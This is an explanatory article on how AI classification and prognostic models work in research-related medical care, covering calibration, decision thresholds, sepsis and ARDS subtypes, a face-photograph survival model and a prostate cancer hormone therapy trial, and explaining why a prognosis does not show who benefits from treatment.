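# AI patient classification and prognosis in research-related care, and their influence on treatment decisions

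## Background on AI classification, prognosis and research-related care

Artificial intelligence (AI) models in medicine use information about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, to produce a statement about that patient's illness, called the output. In patient classification, the output places the patient in a group, such as a disease subtype or a risk category. In prognosis, it estimates what will happen to the patient over a stated period. Researchers publish thousands of such models a year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction model studies. At least 731 studies of diagnostic and prognostic models for covid-19 appeared in the first twelve months of the pandemic. "AI" is a loose label in this field, and the guideline uses a single checklist for older regression equations and newer machine-learning methods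 because both do the same job.

Some of these outputs reach doctors while researchers are still studying them. Research-related care is diagnosis or treatment that a person receives while a study is producing or testing information about that person. Their treatment may then depend on an output before anyone knows whether acting on it helps.

### Classification and prognosis

Collins and colleagues distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that something will happen later. Classification mostly belongs with diagnosis, but some classes, such as "high risk of stroke", are based on a prognosis.

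Ovarian tumours offer an ordinary example of classification. Before operating, the surgeon needs to know whether the tumour is likely to be benign or malignant, because a malignant one calls for a more extensive operation. A model called ADNEX estimates the probability of malignancy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a worked example. ADNEX's developers built it on data from 5,909 patients, and a later study tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The model produces a percentage, which becomes a class, "treat as malignant" or "treat as benign", only once somebody sets a cut-off.

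The most familiar prognosis is probably the heart-risk score. In the United States, doctors can use a set of equations called PREVENT to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the 2026 US cholesterol guideline, which relies on these equations. The guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5%, and lists them as reasonable from 3% after a discussion between doctor and patient. If an estimate of 6% is sound, the patient belongs to a group in which about 6 in 100 people will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

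A bad prognosis can lead to more treatment in some settings and less in others. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of less treatment. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients who are likely to do badly, and when ventilators are short in a pandemic, doctors may keep them for patients with good prospects. What doctors do with a prognosis depends on the treatment policy, meaning the rule or habit that determines which patients get which treatment. A prognostic marker, which predicts how patients will fare, also differs from a treatment-predictive marker, which identifies who gains more from one treatment than from another.

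### Discrimination, calibration and the decision threshold

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has the outcome and one who does not, in which the patient with the outcome gets the higher estimate. For example, a model might assess four women with ovarian tumours, giving estimates of 60% and 30% to the two who have cancer and 40% and 10% to the two who do not. The woman with cancer has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the 894 women in the ADNEX test, Van Calster and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.91, which means the model correctly ordered about 91% of the nearly 200,000 pairs of one malignant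 and one benign tumour.

Prognosis tends to be less accurate near the end of life. The systematic review *Determining six-month prognosis among people with dementia living in care homes* lists tools with AUCs between 0.41 and 0.74. One of them, the Palliative Prognostic Index, scored 0.48, about the same as guessing.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model assigns a risk of 20% to 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If only 10 do, the model's estimates at that level are double the observed risk, even if it ranks patients very well. Calibration can also hold in one range of risk and fail in another, which an average over all patients can hide. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is accurate for risks up to 20% but overestimates higher ones.

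Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. The four women above would then have estimates of 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.1%. Three of the four pairs would still be in the right order, but a surgeon who took the figures at face value would offer none of the women cancer surgery. Conversely, a model that gave every woman in the ADNEX test an estimate of 49%, the share who had cancer, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one woman from another. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. In the dementia review, three of the twelve studies listed report any assessment of calibration.

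The decision threshold is the predicted risk at which the action changes. For ADNEX a common choice is 10%: at or above it, advanced surgery, and below it, conservative surgery. Behind the figure lies a judgement about harms. Of ten women who each have a risk of exactly 10%, one has cancer on average and nine do not. A surgeon who is only just willing to operate on all ten is accepting nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer properly, and so is treating the benefit to that one woman as nine times the harm to each of the others. In general, for a threshold *t*, the ratio of harm to benefit is

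*t* / (1 − *t*),

which is 1 to 9 at a threshold of 10%, 1 to 19 at 5%, and 2 to 3 at 40%.

Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated risk of 25% could therefore get the larger operation from one surgeon and the smaller one from another. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold must be set for medical reasons, and that it is a mistake to look for the cut-off with the best statistical score, because such scores usually give a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equal weight. For the same reason, they argue that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful.

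A threshold also means little unless the risk score is calibrated, as heart-risk scores show. The equations that US doctors used before PREVENT overestimated ten-year risk, Patient Care Online (2026) reports. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a digest of the new guideline, PREVENT estimates are about 40–50% lower. A man with an 8% risk on the old equations would have a risk of about 4–4.8% on the new ones. If the cut-off for considering a statin had stayed at 5%, he would have fallen below it with no change in his health. The new guideline lowered the cut-off to 3%, which about as many US adults reach on the new equations as reached 5% on the old ones. Trial evidence also supported the new cut-off, since statins did more good than harm in people whose ten-year event rate was 3% or more.

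### How research differs from care

The usual American account of the difference between practice and research comes from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979. The report defines practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient" that have a reasonable expectation of success, and research as activity that tests a hypothesis and contributes to generalisable knowledge. The distinction depends on purpose, so a surgeon who tries something new on one patient is not necessarily doing research, although the commission wanted radical innovations to be formally researched early on.

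Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model", in which research and practice are mutually exclusive. The commission did accept that the two often happen together, as when a trial evaluates a therapy, and it required review of any activity with a research element.

US regulations define research by its aim of producing generalisable knowledge. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics committees (the bodies that must approve research on people), notes that it is not always obvious whether a project meets this definition. A hospital that adopts a model to improve its own wards is typically not doing research, but it may be if it intends to apply the lessons more widely. The model's output and the patient's treatment could be the same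 in both cases.

The same prognostic model can serve both research and care. *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson's disease* lists personalised treatment among the uses of such models, along with better recruitment, randomisation and analysis of trials. Treatment decisions require a better model than trials do. A model with an AUC of 0.65 may well help a statistician balance the two arms of a trial, where errors about individuals partly cancel out, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a treatment from a particular person. A mistake in an output that stays in the research file makes the study somewhat less accurate, but the same mistake can harm the patient if the treating clinician has the output before making a decision.

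### Three routes from a study's output to a patient's treatment

Sometimes a study protocol assigns treatment based on an AI model's output. For example, participants above a certain predicted risk might get the stronger drug and everyone else the standard one. *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, a guidance page from the US National Institutes of Health whose title uses the federal government's new term for AI, lists assigning participants to groups as one use of an existing model in a study. The MRCT Center describes a related use, the companion diagnostic, which is a test that supplies information essential to using a particular drug safely and effectively. Software in such a role may also legally count as a medical device. When the protocol assigns treatment this way, the treating clinician has little left to decide, because whoever wrote the threshold into the protocol already made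 the choice, perhaps a year before the patient arrived.

Perhaps more often, the study shows the clinician a percentage or a class, and the clinician and patient decide what to do. This looks safer, since someone who knows the case can disregard a figure that makes no sense. How much safer depends on whether clinicians do so, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, is a reason to doubt that they will. The MRCT Center asks ethics committees to check that investigators and clinicians review outputs before these influence a participant's care, and that the protocol contains safeguards against following an output in place of one's own judgement.

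The least planned way for AI to influence treatment is through a result produced only for research. Suppose a team is testing whether software can detect cancer on CT scans, one of NIH's examples of a study about AI itself, and doesn't intend the outputs to guide care. If the software marks a shadow on a participant's lung, someone on the team may think the participant's doctor should know. The MRCT Center has ethics committees ask in advance whether participants should receive clinically relevant results and whether the study should recommend follow-up with a healthcare provider. Withholding a real finding may delay treatment, while disclosing a false one may lead to a biopsy because of software whose error rate the study had set out to measure.

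A single study can affect treatment through more than one of these routes. For example, a trial may assign a drug by protocol and also leave the model's percentage in the patient's notes, where another doctor uses it for a different decision.

### The radiotherapy example

Our running example is adapted from a hypothetical cancer centre that van Amsterdam and colleagues used to make their argument. The centre has been giving all its patients with advanced cancer palliative radiotherapy, which is radiation meant to relieve symptoms or gain some time, with no prospect of cure. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised the centre to reduce over-treatment. The centre now wants to reserve the therapy for the patients who will live longest, assuming that for them the side effects are worth bearing.

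Researchers therefore train a model on the centre's past records. The model uses how fast a patient's tumour was growing before treatment to estimate the probability that the patient will be alive in six months. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so patients who have them get lower estimates.

In the original version, the centre applies the prediction as a rule. Suppose instead that the model is part of a study of 1,000 people with advanced cancer, and that their oncologists see its predictions when choosing who gets radiotherapy. The prediction is 70% for one patient and 30% for another. The oncologists have no protocol for using these figures, but everyone at the centre knows the thinking about side effects and long survivors. The study records the predictions, the treatment choices and how many patients are alive six months later. It is research because the team wants to learn how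 well the model predicts, but it is also the only cancer care these 1,000 people are getting.

An AI model trained on data from past patients produces a classification or prognosis for a new patient. A clinician reads this output and chooses a treatment, which affects the patient's outcome. An ethics committee, and in some cases a regulator, supervises the whole process.

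## How a patient class or risk estimate is produced

Researchers build a prognostic model from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They choose which facts about each patient the model will use (the inputs) and what it should predict (the outcome label), and a computer then searches for the relation between the two. This is called supervised learning. Disease subtypes often come from a different process, in which the computer has no labels to learn from and groups patients who resemble one another.

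### From past records to a risk estimate

In *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a model that uses only a photograph of the face to predict the survival of people with cancer. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final paper in October 2026.

The team first trained a network to fill in hidden patches of more than 40 million face images that carried no medical information. They then continued the training on photographs of 34,389 cancer patients, each paired with that patient's survival record. The finished model had a C-index of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a network trained on the patients' photographs alone. The C-index, a version of the AUC for survival times, is the share of pairs in which the patient who died sooner had the higher risk score.

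The outcome label was death, which is among the least ambiguous in medicine. It still needs a time horizon, because someone with a slow but incurable cancer has a low risk of dying within 90 days but a high risk within five years. Haugg and colleagues trained the network to rank patients by survival, without one fixed horizon, and planned to check its accuracy at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

Some patients are lost to follow-up before the end of the period an estimate covers. Suppose that of 100 patients, ten die in the first three months, 20 move away at three months, and 14 of the remaining 70 die in the next three. Counting the 20 as alive gives a six-month survival of 76%, and leaving them out gives 70%. The standard method multiplies together the survival rates for each period among patients still under observation. Here the rates are 90% for the first three months and 80% (56 of 70) for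 the next three, which gives 72%. That figure is right only if the patients who left had the same prospects as those who stayed, so it is too high if many of them left for a hospice.

During fitting, the computer adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce a penalty. Here the penalty depended on how the network ranked patients, and it increased when a patient who died early had a lower score than one who lived longer. The resulting score lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability.

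A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers test it on patients they left out. Haugg and colleagues held back 3,822 patients from the same Boston records, then also tested the model on 4,892 patients at Maastro, a radiotherapy clinic in the Netherlands. In Boston, each 0.1 rise in the score was associated with a 17% higher death rate, after adjustment for age, cancer site and several other factors. The association was weaker at Maastro, at 9%, even though the team adjusted for fewer factors there.

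The last step is choosing a decision threshold, and the study gives no medical basis for one. In one analysis the team split patients at a score of 0.5, but no treatment depended on the split. A cut-off chosen in one hospital may also mean something different in another. The median score was 0.4 in the Dutch clinic, while typical scores for the two sexes in Boston were 0.21 and 0.36, so a rule that flagged everyone above 0.4 would flag about half of the Dutch patients and probably a smaller share of the Boston ones. Errors are large even among the highest scores. According to the published figures in IBTimes UK's *Your Selfie Could Soon Sit in Your Medical Record*, 64 of the 122 patients with the highest scores died within 90 days and 58 did not.

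### The missing comparison with doctors

Oncologists already look at their patients' faces. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*, Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, objected that the research team had not measured doctors' own assessments of patients' general health and fitness. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the AI score adds anything to those assessments. *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, who would next want to make the best prediction possible from what the clinician already has, add the face model, and measure the improvement.

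The developers have a partial answer. In The Straits Times article *AI tool predicts cancer survival chances with single face photo, study finds*, Raymond Mak, a radiation oncologist on the team, calls the tool "one more piece of information" and says that doctors are generally not very good at estimating life expectancy near the end of life. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where he works, reported that an earlier model, FaceAge, predicted short-term survival better than clinicians did in patients having palliative radiotherapy. That result supports his view of doctors, but a model can predict survival better than doctors and still add little to what they had already noticed.

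The adjusted results suggest a good deal of overlap. Before adjustment, each rise of 0.1 in the Boston score was associated with a 32% higher death rate. This fell to 17% once the team adjusted for age, sex, cancer site, the aim of treatment and a few other factors. Adjusting for a measure of fitness would probably have reduced it further, and Saria's experiment would show by how much.

### Past treatment inside the estimate

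A model fitted to past records estimates P(outcome | features), the probability of the outcome among patients with the same features. Those patients received treatment, and the treatment affected what happened to them. For a patient with features *x*, and a single treatment that doctors either gave or withheld,

P(alive | *x*) = P(alive | *x*, treated) × P(treated | *x*) + P(alive | *x*, untreated) × P(untreated | *x*).

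The terms P(treated | *x*) and P(untreated | *x*) describe the old treatment policy. At the cancer centre in our running example, every past patient had palliative radiotherapy, so P(treated | *x*) is 1 and the second half of the sum is zero. The estimate of 30% for a patient with a fast-growing tumour is therefore that patient's chance of being alive in six months *with* radiotherapy. An oncologist might read it as the outlook for the disease itself and withhold the radiotherapy, but the model has no data on patients who did not receive it.

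Suppose a second centre gave radiotherapy to a random half of its patients with fast-growing tumours, and that 30% of the treated and 10% of the untreated were alive at six months. A model trained there would estimate the same patient's chance of being alive at six months as 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. Both models could be perfectly calibrated in their own hospitals, and their estimates would differ only because the doctors had different treatment habits.

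Likewise, every patient in the face-photograph model's Boston records had radiotherapy at some point between 2008 and 2023. Haugg and colleagues suggest that the model could flag patients unlikely to tolerate aggressive therapy, but their data cannot show how such patients would have fared without radiotherapy.

### Classes found without an outcome label

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe lung injury that can follow illnesses as different as pneumonia and pancreatitis. Doctors diagnose both from a list of signs, and many researchers suspect that each diagnosis covers several illnesses, which might explain why so many drugs have failed in trials. Since nobody knows a patient's "true" subtype, there are no labels to train a model on.

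Clustering is one way to define patient classes. In the common version, k-means, researchers choose the number of groups. The computer places that many centre points among the patients, assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. *Sepsis subphenotypes*, a review, describes the best-known use, a 2019 study in which researchers clustered 20,189 sepsis patients on 29 routine measurements from their first six hours in hospital. They found four groups, which they named α, β, γ and δ. A new patient joins the group with the nearest centre.

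Latent class analysis is more explicit about uncertainty. It assumes that the patients are a mixture of hidden classes, each with its own typical pattern of results, and estimates the size π and the pattern *f* of every class. The probability that a patient with results *x* belongs to class *k* is then

P(class *k* | *x*) = π<sub>k</sub> *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub> *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*).

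If 30% of patients belong to class A and 70% to class B, and a patient's blood results are four times as common in A as in B, the probability that the patient is in class A is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. Researchers often then assign the patient to the more likely class. The entry in the notes would be "class A" whether the probability was 63% or 99%.

In 2014, Calfee and colleagues used blood markers of inflammation and other data to identify two classes of ARDS, now known as hyperinflammatory and hypoinflammatory. The classes are prognostic. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that 90-day mortality was 44% in the hyperinflammatory class and 23% in the hypoinflammatory class in one trial, and 51% and 19% in another.

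### Whether the classes stay the same

Classifications agree well when researchers use the same kind of data. *Mortality and Causative Pathogens of Sepsis Differ by Molecular Phenotype* reports a new latent class analysis of 1,485 Dutch patients, which again produced two classes that closely matched the earlier ones (AUC 0.93). Three research groups with competing sepsis schemes, all based on gene activity in blood, classified the same 1,122 patients. In *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis*, Scicluna, Cano-Gamez and colleagues (2025) report that the schemes overlapped enough to merge into three consensus classes, which an 18-gene test can assign.

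Classification schemes that use different kinds of data mostly don't agree. By 2023 researchers had proposed more than 100 sepsis subtypes. van Amstel, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering heterogeneity in sepsis*, applied four schemes to the same 522 patients, one using mainly routine clinical data, one using blood markers and two using gene activity. The association between pairs of schemes ranged from 0.09 to 0.46, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Where the sample is taken also matters. Shao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, note that classes from lung fluid only partly overlap with classes from blood, so a "hyperinflammatory" patient may not have especially inflamed lungs.

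The number of classes is partly a modelling choice. In *Endotyping in ARDS*, a different latent class model found three groups. The mild and severe groups fell almost entirely within the two older classes, but the 86 patients in the middle group split about evenly between them. Class names can also refer to different groups in different studies, so a doctor who reads "α" in a chart needs to know which classification it comes from. *NPCNet* (2026), which describes a newer clustering method, reuses the four Greek letters for groups with other profiles. Its α patients have abnormalities in almost every organ system, whereas the α patients of 2019 had the least organ dysfunction.

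The share of patients in each group changes from one hospital to another. The table compares the shares for the 2019 groups, taken from *Aiming for precision*, with those van Amstel and colleagues found when they applied the same cluster centres in two Dutch intensive care units.

| Class | Typical features | Share in 2019 | Mortality in 2019 | Share in Dutch units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | less organ dysfunction | 33% | 2% | 1% |
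| β | more chronic illness, kidney dysfunction | 27% | 5% | 2% |
| γ | more inflammation, higher temperature | 27% | 15% | 61% |
| δ | higher lactate, low blood pressure | 13% | 32% | 36% |

The 2019 patients came from emergency departments and the Dutch patients were already in intensive care, so some shift in class sizes is natural. But a scheme that puts 97% of patients into two of its four classes is much less useful for telling them apart. *Biological subphenotypes in patients hospitalized with suspected infection in Thailand* found that the blood-marker model from North America classed 78% of the sicker patients as hyperinflammatory, a much larger share than in earlier reports.

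A patient's class can also change within days. In *Temporal Transitions of the Hyperinflammatory and Hypoinflammatory Phenotypes in Critical Illness*, van Amstel, Bartek and colleagues reclassified Dutch patients each day, and the hyperinflammatory share fell from 36% on the day of admission to 16% two days later and 6% on day four. Most of this change looks like recovery. In *Inflammatory subphenotypes previously identified in ARDS are associated with mortality*, which covers patients who left intensive care alive, 193 of the 269 who were hyperinflammatory on arrival were hypoinflammatory at discharge, and only six patients changed from hypoinflammatory to hyperinflammatory.

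Schemes with more classes seem to be less stable over time. In *Temporal robustness of biomarker-based classification algorithms for sepsis* (2025), researchers measured 30 blood markers in 345 patients every eight hours and sorted the patients into three classes each time. About 65% of patient pairs either stayed together or stayed apart from one classification to the next. That is only somewhat higher than the 54% or so expected if patients were shuffled at random among classes of the same sizes. By contrast, Shao and colleagues cite an analysis in which the two ARDS classes were relatively stable over 28 days. The disagreement may come partly from the methods, but a class assigned at admission could well be out of date when a doctor uses it to choose a drug on day three.

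Classes derived without outcome labels can also reflect past treatment. In the Dutch part of the study by Scicluna and colleagues, about 62% of patients in two of the consensus classes were receiving corticosteroids on admission to intensive care, compared with 38% in the third. Any difference in death rates between the classes may therefore be partly due to the steroids.

### Errors that travel with an output

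The label a model is trained to predict can be a poor proxy for what the clinician wants to know. The face-photograph model predicts death, but its developers suggest using it to judge how well a patient will tolerate treatment. A patient with an aggressive tumour may tolerate radiotherapy well but die early, and a frail patient with a slow-growing tumour may live for years after treatment that made them miserable. The period over which deaths are counted can also mislead. In *NPCNet*, 46% of the δ patients died in hospital, but about 70% died in hospital or within a year of discharge. A model trained only on hospital deaths would count the roughly 24% who died after discharge as survivors.

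Missing inputs cause problems in both building and using a model. Of the 2,499 sepsis patients in the Dutch cohort, only 522 had enough data for van Amstel and colleagues to apply at least three of the four schemes. *Identification of subclasses of sepsis that showed different clinical outcomes* (2018) dropped every measurement that was missing for more than 40% of patients. At the bedside, software may fill a gap with a typical value, which makes an unusual patient look ordinary. Gaps are rarely random, since doctors tend to order a test when something worries them.

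A model can be accurate across all patients together but perform poorly in some groups. For the face-photograph model, the C-index ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.88 across groups by race, age and diagnosis. The Boston test group was 88% white and 5% Black, with fewer than 200 Black patients. There were so few data on Hispanic patients that the estimated effect of a 0.1 rise in the score ranged from a slightly lower death rate to one 30 times as high. Bober points out that a companion measure, how old a patient looks for their age, had no significant association with survival in Black patients after adjustment, although the survival score did. With small groups, it is hard to know whether the model fails or the study has too few patients to tell.

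Two equally accurate models can also give the same person different estimates. Suppose the 1,000 patients in our radiotherapy study divide evenly into four groups, by whether the tumour is growing slowly or fast and whether the patient's weight is stable or falling. Six-month survival is 90% with a slow tumour and stable weight, 10% with a fast tumour and falling weight, and 50% in each of the two mixed groups. A model that uses only tumour growth gives 70% to patients with a slow tumour and 30% to those with a fast one. A model that uses only weight gives 70% to patients whose weight is stable and 30% to those whose weight is falling. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and both have an AUC of 0.70 (counting ties as half).

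For the 500 patients in the mixed groups, however, the models disagree. One model gives a woman with a slow tumour who is losing weight a 70% chance of being alive in six months, and the other gives her 30%. An oncologist with a 50% cut-off would treat her under one model but not the other. Neither the AUC nor a calibration check would reveal the disagreement, because both models do equally well on them. The study team could find it by running both models on the same patients. A model that used both tumour growth and weight loss would give her 50%, but only if somebody had recorded her weight.

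## Why a prognosis does not show which treatment will help

Suppose the study team had recorded everyone's weight, and the woman with a slow tumour and falling weight had received an accurate estimate of a 50% chance of being alive in six months. Her oncologist would still not know whether to give her radiotherapy, because that depends on how much the treatment would change her chances, which an estimate of survival does not show.

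### The treatment effect

Let *Y*<sub>1</sub> be a patient's outcome with a treatment and *Y*<sub>0</sub> the same patient's outcome without it, each scored 1 for alive and 0 for dead at the end of the period. The treatment effect for patients with features *x* is

E[*Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub> | *x*],

where E stands for the average over all patients with those features. A prognostic model estimates a single average, whereas the treatment effect is the gap between two.

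A patient either gets the treatment or does not, so nobody sees both *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>0</sub> for the same person. Medical records therefore contain a label for survival but none for benefit, and researchers have to compare groups. The comparison is fair only if the treated and untreated groups started with the same prospects, which randomisation ensures on average. In the radiotherapy example, the second cancer centre randomised treatment for fast-growing tumours and found that radiotherapy raised survival from 10% to 30%, an effect of 20 percentage points. The effect for slow-growing tumours is unknown, because 70% survival with radiotherapy could mean no benefit if survival without it were also 70%, or a benefit of 30 percentage points if it were 40%.

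The patients at highest risk may not be the ones a treatment helps most. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a tenth in group A, from 40% to 36%, and by half in group B, from 20% to 10%. If each group has 1,000 patients and a hospital has enough of the drug for only one group, it would prevent 40 deaths by treating group A and 100 by treating group B. If it allocated the drug by prognosis, it would choose group A, and a more accurate prognostic model would only make that choice more consistent.

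Any marker that separates group A from group B here is both prognostic and treatment-predictive. Many markers are only prognostic. In the PROFILE trial in Crohn's disease, for example, a prognostic blood marker did not identify which patients gained more from early intensive treatment. Medical papers usually shorten "treatment-predictive" to "predictive", which can be confusing because a prognosis is also a prediction.

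### When high risk does mean large benefit

Doctors often treat by risk, and they have a good argument for it. When a treatment prevents a bad outcome,

absolute benefit = risk without treatment × relative reduction.

If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, a 20% risk falls by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1. Side effects often have little to do with how severe the disease is, so the balance of benefit to harm improves as the risk rises. In such cases, it is sound to treat everyone above a certain level of risk, and the doctor needs a good prognostic model to identify them. Heart-risk scores are based on this reasoning.

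Specialists in trial analysis support the case. In *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020), the researchers behind the PATH statement, a guide to predicting who benefits from treatment, object to treating the whole trial population as the reference group for each patient. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* describes risk without treatment as a robust predictor of benefit in the PATH approach, and applies the same idea to health records by comparing two kinds of blood-pressure drug in three databases. For patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice between the drugs made a negligible absolute difference to all three outcomes the drugs should prevent.

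The argument fails when the relative reduction varies between patients, as it does between groups A and B. In real diseases this might happen because a tumour lacks the drug's target, or because a very ill patient is likely to die of something the drug doesn't affect. Researchers can try to model the variation, but *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* warns of overfitting when a model lets each feature change the effect of treatment. The older method of checking one subgroup after another is no safer. According to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, guidelines have long cautioned that it carries a high risk of both false positives and false negatives. Without good evidence that the relative effect varies, it is probably better to assume that it is constant.

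### Interaction tests and why they need large trials

To establish whether a marker predicts who benefits from a treatment, researchers need to test for a treatment-by-marker interaction in randomised data. They divide trial participants by marker result, calculate the benefit of treatment in each group, and test whether the two benefits differ by more than chance would explain. In the example above, the interaction is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

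Whether a treatment helps some patients more than others can depend on whether the benefit is measured in absolute or relative terms. A drug that cuts every patient's risk by a quarter gives high-risk patients a larger absolute benefit than low-risk patients, but the same relative benefit. Cancer trials usually report relative effects as hazard ratios, where 0.5 means that the treatment halves the rate of events. A significant difference in hazard ratios between groups is therefore evidence that the relative effect differs, beyond high-risk patients having more to gain.

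When a treatment is tested separately in each group, a significant result in only one group does not show that the treatment works only there, because significance also depends on how many patients and deaths each group has. A drug could halve the death rate in both groups, with a significant result only in the group where more people died.

Interaction tests need many more patients than tests of the average effect. Suppose a trial divides *N* patients equally between two arms, and the outcome has variance σ² in each. The variance of the estimated treatment effect is

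σ² / (*N*/2) + σ² / (*N*/2) = 4σ² / *N*.

If half the patients are marker-positive, the estimated effect in each half has twice the variance of the estimated average effect, or 8σ² / *N*, and the difference between the two has variance 16σ² / *N*. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

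In groups A and B together, the drug lowers the risk of death from 30% to 23% on average. A trial needs about 1,240 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 6,300 to have the same chance of detecting the 6-point difference in the drug's effect between the groups. Few sponsors pay for a trial five times larger than they need to measure the average effect, so most tests of whether the effect differs between groups (interaction tests) have low power, and significant results tend to exaggerate the difference.

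### From harms and benefits to a threshold

Once the treatment effect is known, a decision threshold follows from weighing it against the harm of treatment. Call the risk without treatment *p*, the relative reduction *r*, and the harm of treatment *h*, measured on the same scale as the benefit. Treatment is worthwhile if *r* × *p* is greater than *h*, which means that the threshold for *p* is

*h* / *r*.

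Suppose patients consider the drug's side effects as bad as a 5-point rise in the risk of death. In group B, where *r* is 50%, the threshold is 10%, and the patients' 20% risk is well above it. In group A, where *r* is 10%, the threshold is 50%, and the patients' 40% risk is below it. A doctor who knew only the trial's average result would use an *r* of about 23%, get a threshold of 21%, and wrongly treat group A but not group B.

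Researchers often judge a prognostic model by its net benefit at a threshold *t*:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t* / (1 − *t*).

TP is the number of patients above the threshold who have the outcome, FP the number above it who don't, and *n* the total number of patients. The last factor is the ratio of harm to benefit, which was also the basis for the 10% cut-off for ovarian tumours. The formula subtracts unnecessary treatments, weighted by this ratio, from properly treated patients.

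The table compares this measure, at the doctor's threshold of 21%, with a calculation that uses the true treatment effects. That calculation takes the deaths prevented per patient and subtracts *h* times the share of patients treated. The columns have different units, so only the order within each column matters.

| Who gets the drug | Net benefit from predicted risk | Deaths prevented minus harm |
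|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Group A only | 0.118 | −0.005 |
| Everyone | 0.109 | 0.020 |
| Group B only | −0.009 | 0.025 |

The usual formula makes the worst policy look like the best. It assumes that everyone who would have the outcome without treatment benefits equally from it, that treatment harms everyone else equally, and that the same weighting of benefit against harm suits all patients. It also requires outcome data from untreated people. These assumptions are plausible for the ovarian model, since most women with a malignant tumour could benefit from the larger operation. They are much less plausible when a prognosis guides the choice of a drug.

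### The hormone therapy test in RTOG 9408

Men with prostate cancer that has not spread often have radiotherapy, and many also take hormone therapy for a few months. The drugs suppress testosterone and can cause hot flushes, low libido, weaker bones and muscle loss. Guidelines recommend the drugs according to prognosis, although most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to identify which men hormone therapy helps. Several of the researchers worked for Artera, the US company that sells the resulting test.

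The model uses scanned slides of the patient's biopsy and clinical data such as the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the cancer looks. The team first trained a network to recognise tissue features from more than 2.5 million image patches, without using patient outcomes. They then trained the treatment model on data from 2,024 men in two trials, one in which every man had hormone therapy and one in which none did. The model scores how much hormone therapy should help each patient. The team called the top third of scores "positive", partly because that cut-off gave the largest difference in treatment effect in the data set aside for tuning.

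In the training data, whether a man had hormone therapy depended on which trial he had joined, so the model could have learned differences between the trials instead of the effect of the drugs. The validation was much stronger because the team locked the model and applied it to 1,594 men from NRG/RTOG 9408, a trial that had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Median follow-up was 14.9 years. The paper describes the two statisticians who ran the validation analysis as independent, but lists both as Artera staff.

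| Men in RTOG 9408 | Distant metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,594) | 9.8% | 5.9% | 3.9 |
| Marker-positive (543) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 |
| Marker-negative (1,051) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |

The interaction was significant (p = 0.01). Among 1,000 men like these, giving hormone therapy only to the 340 or so with a positive result would prevent about 36 metastases. Treating the other 660 as well would prevent about 3 more.

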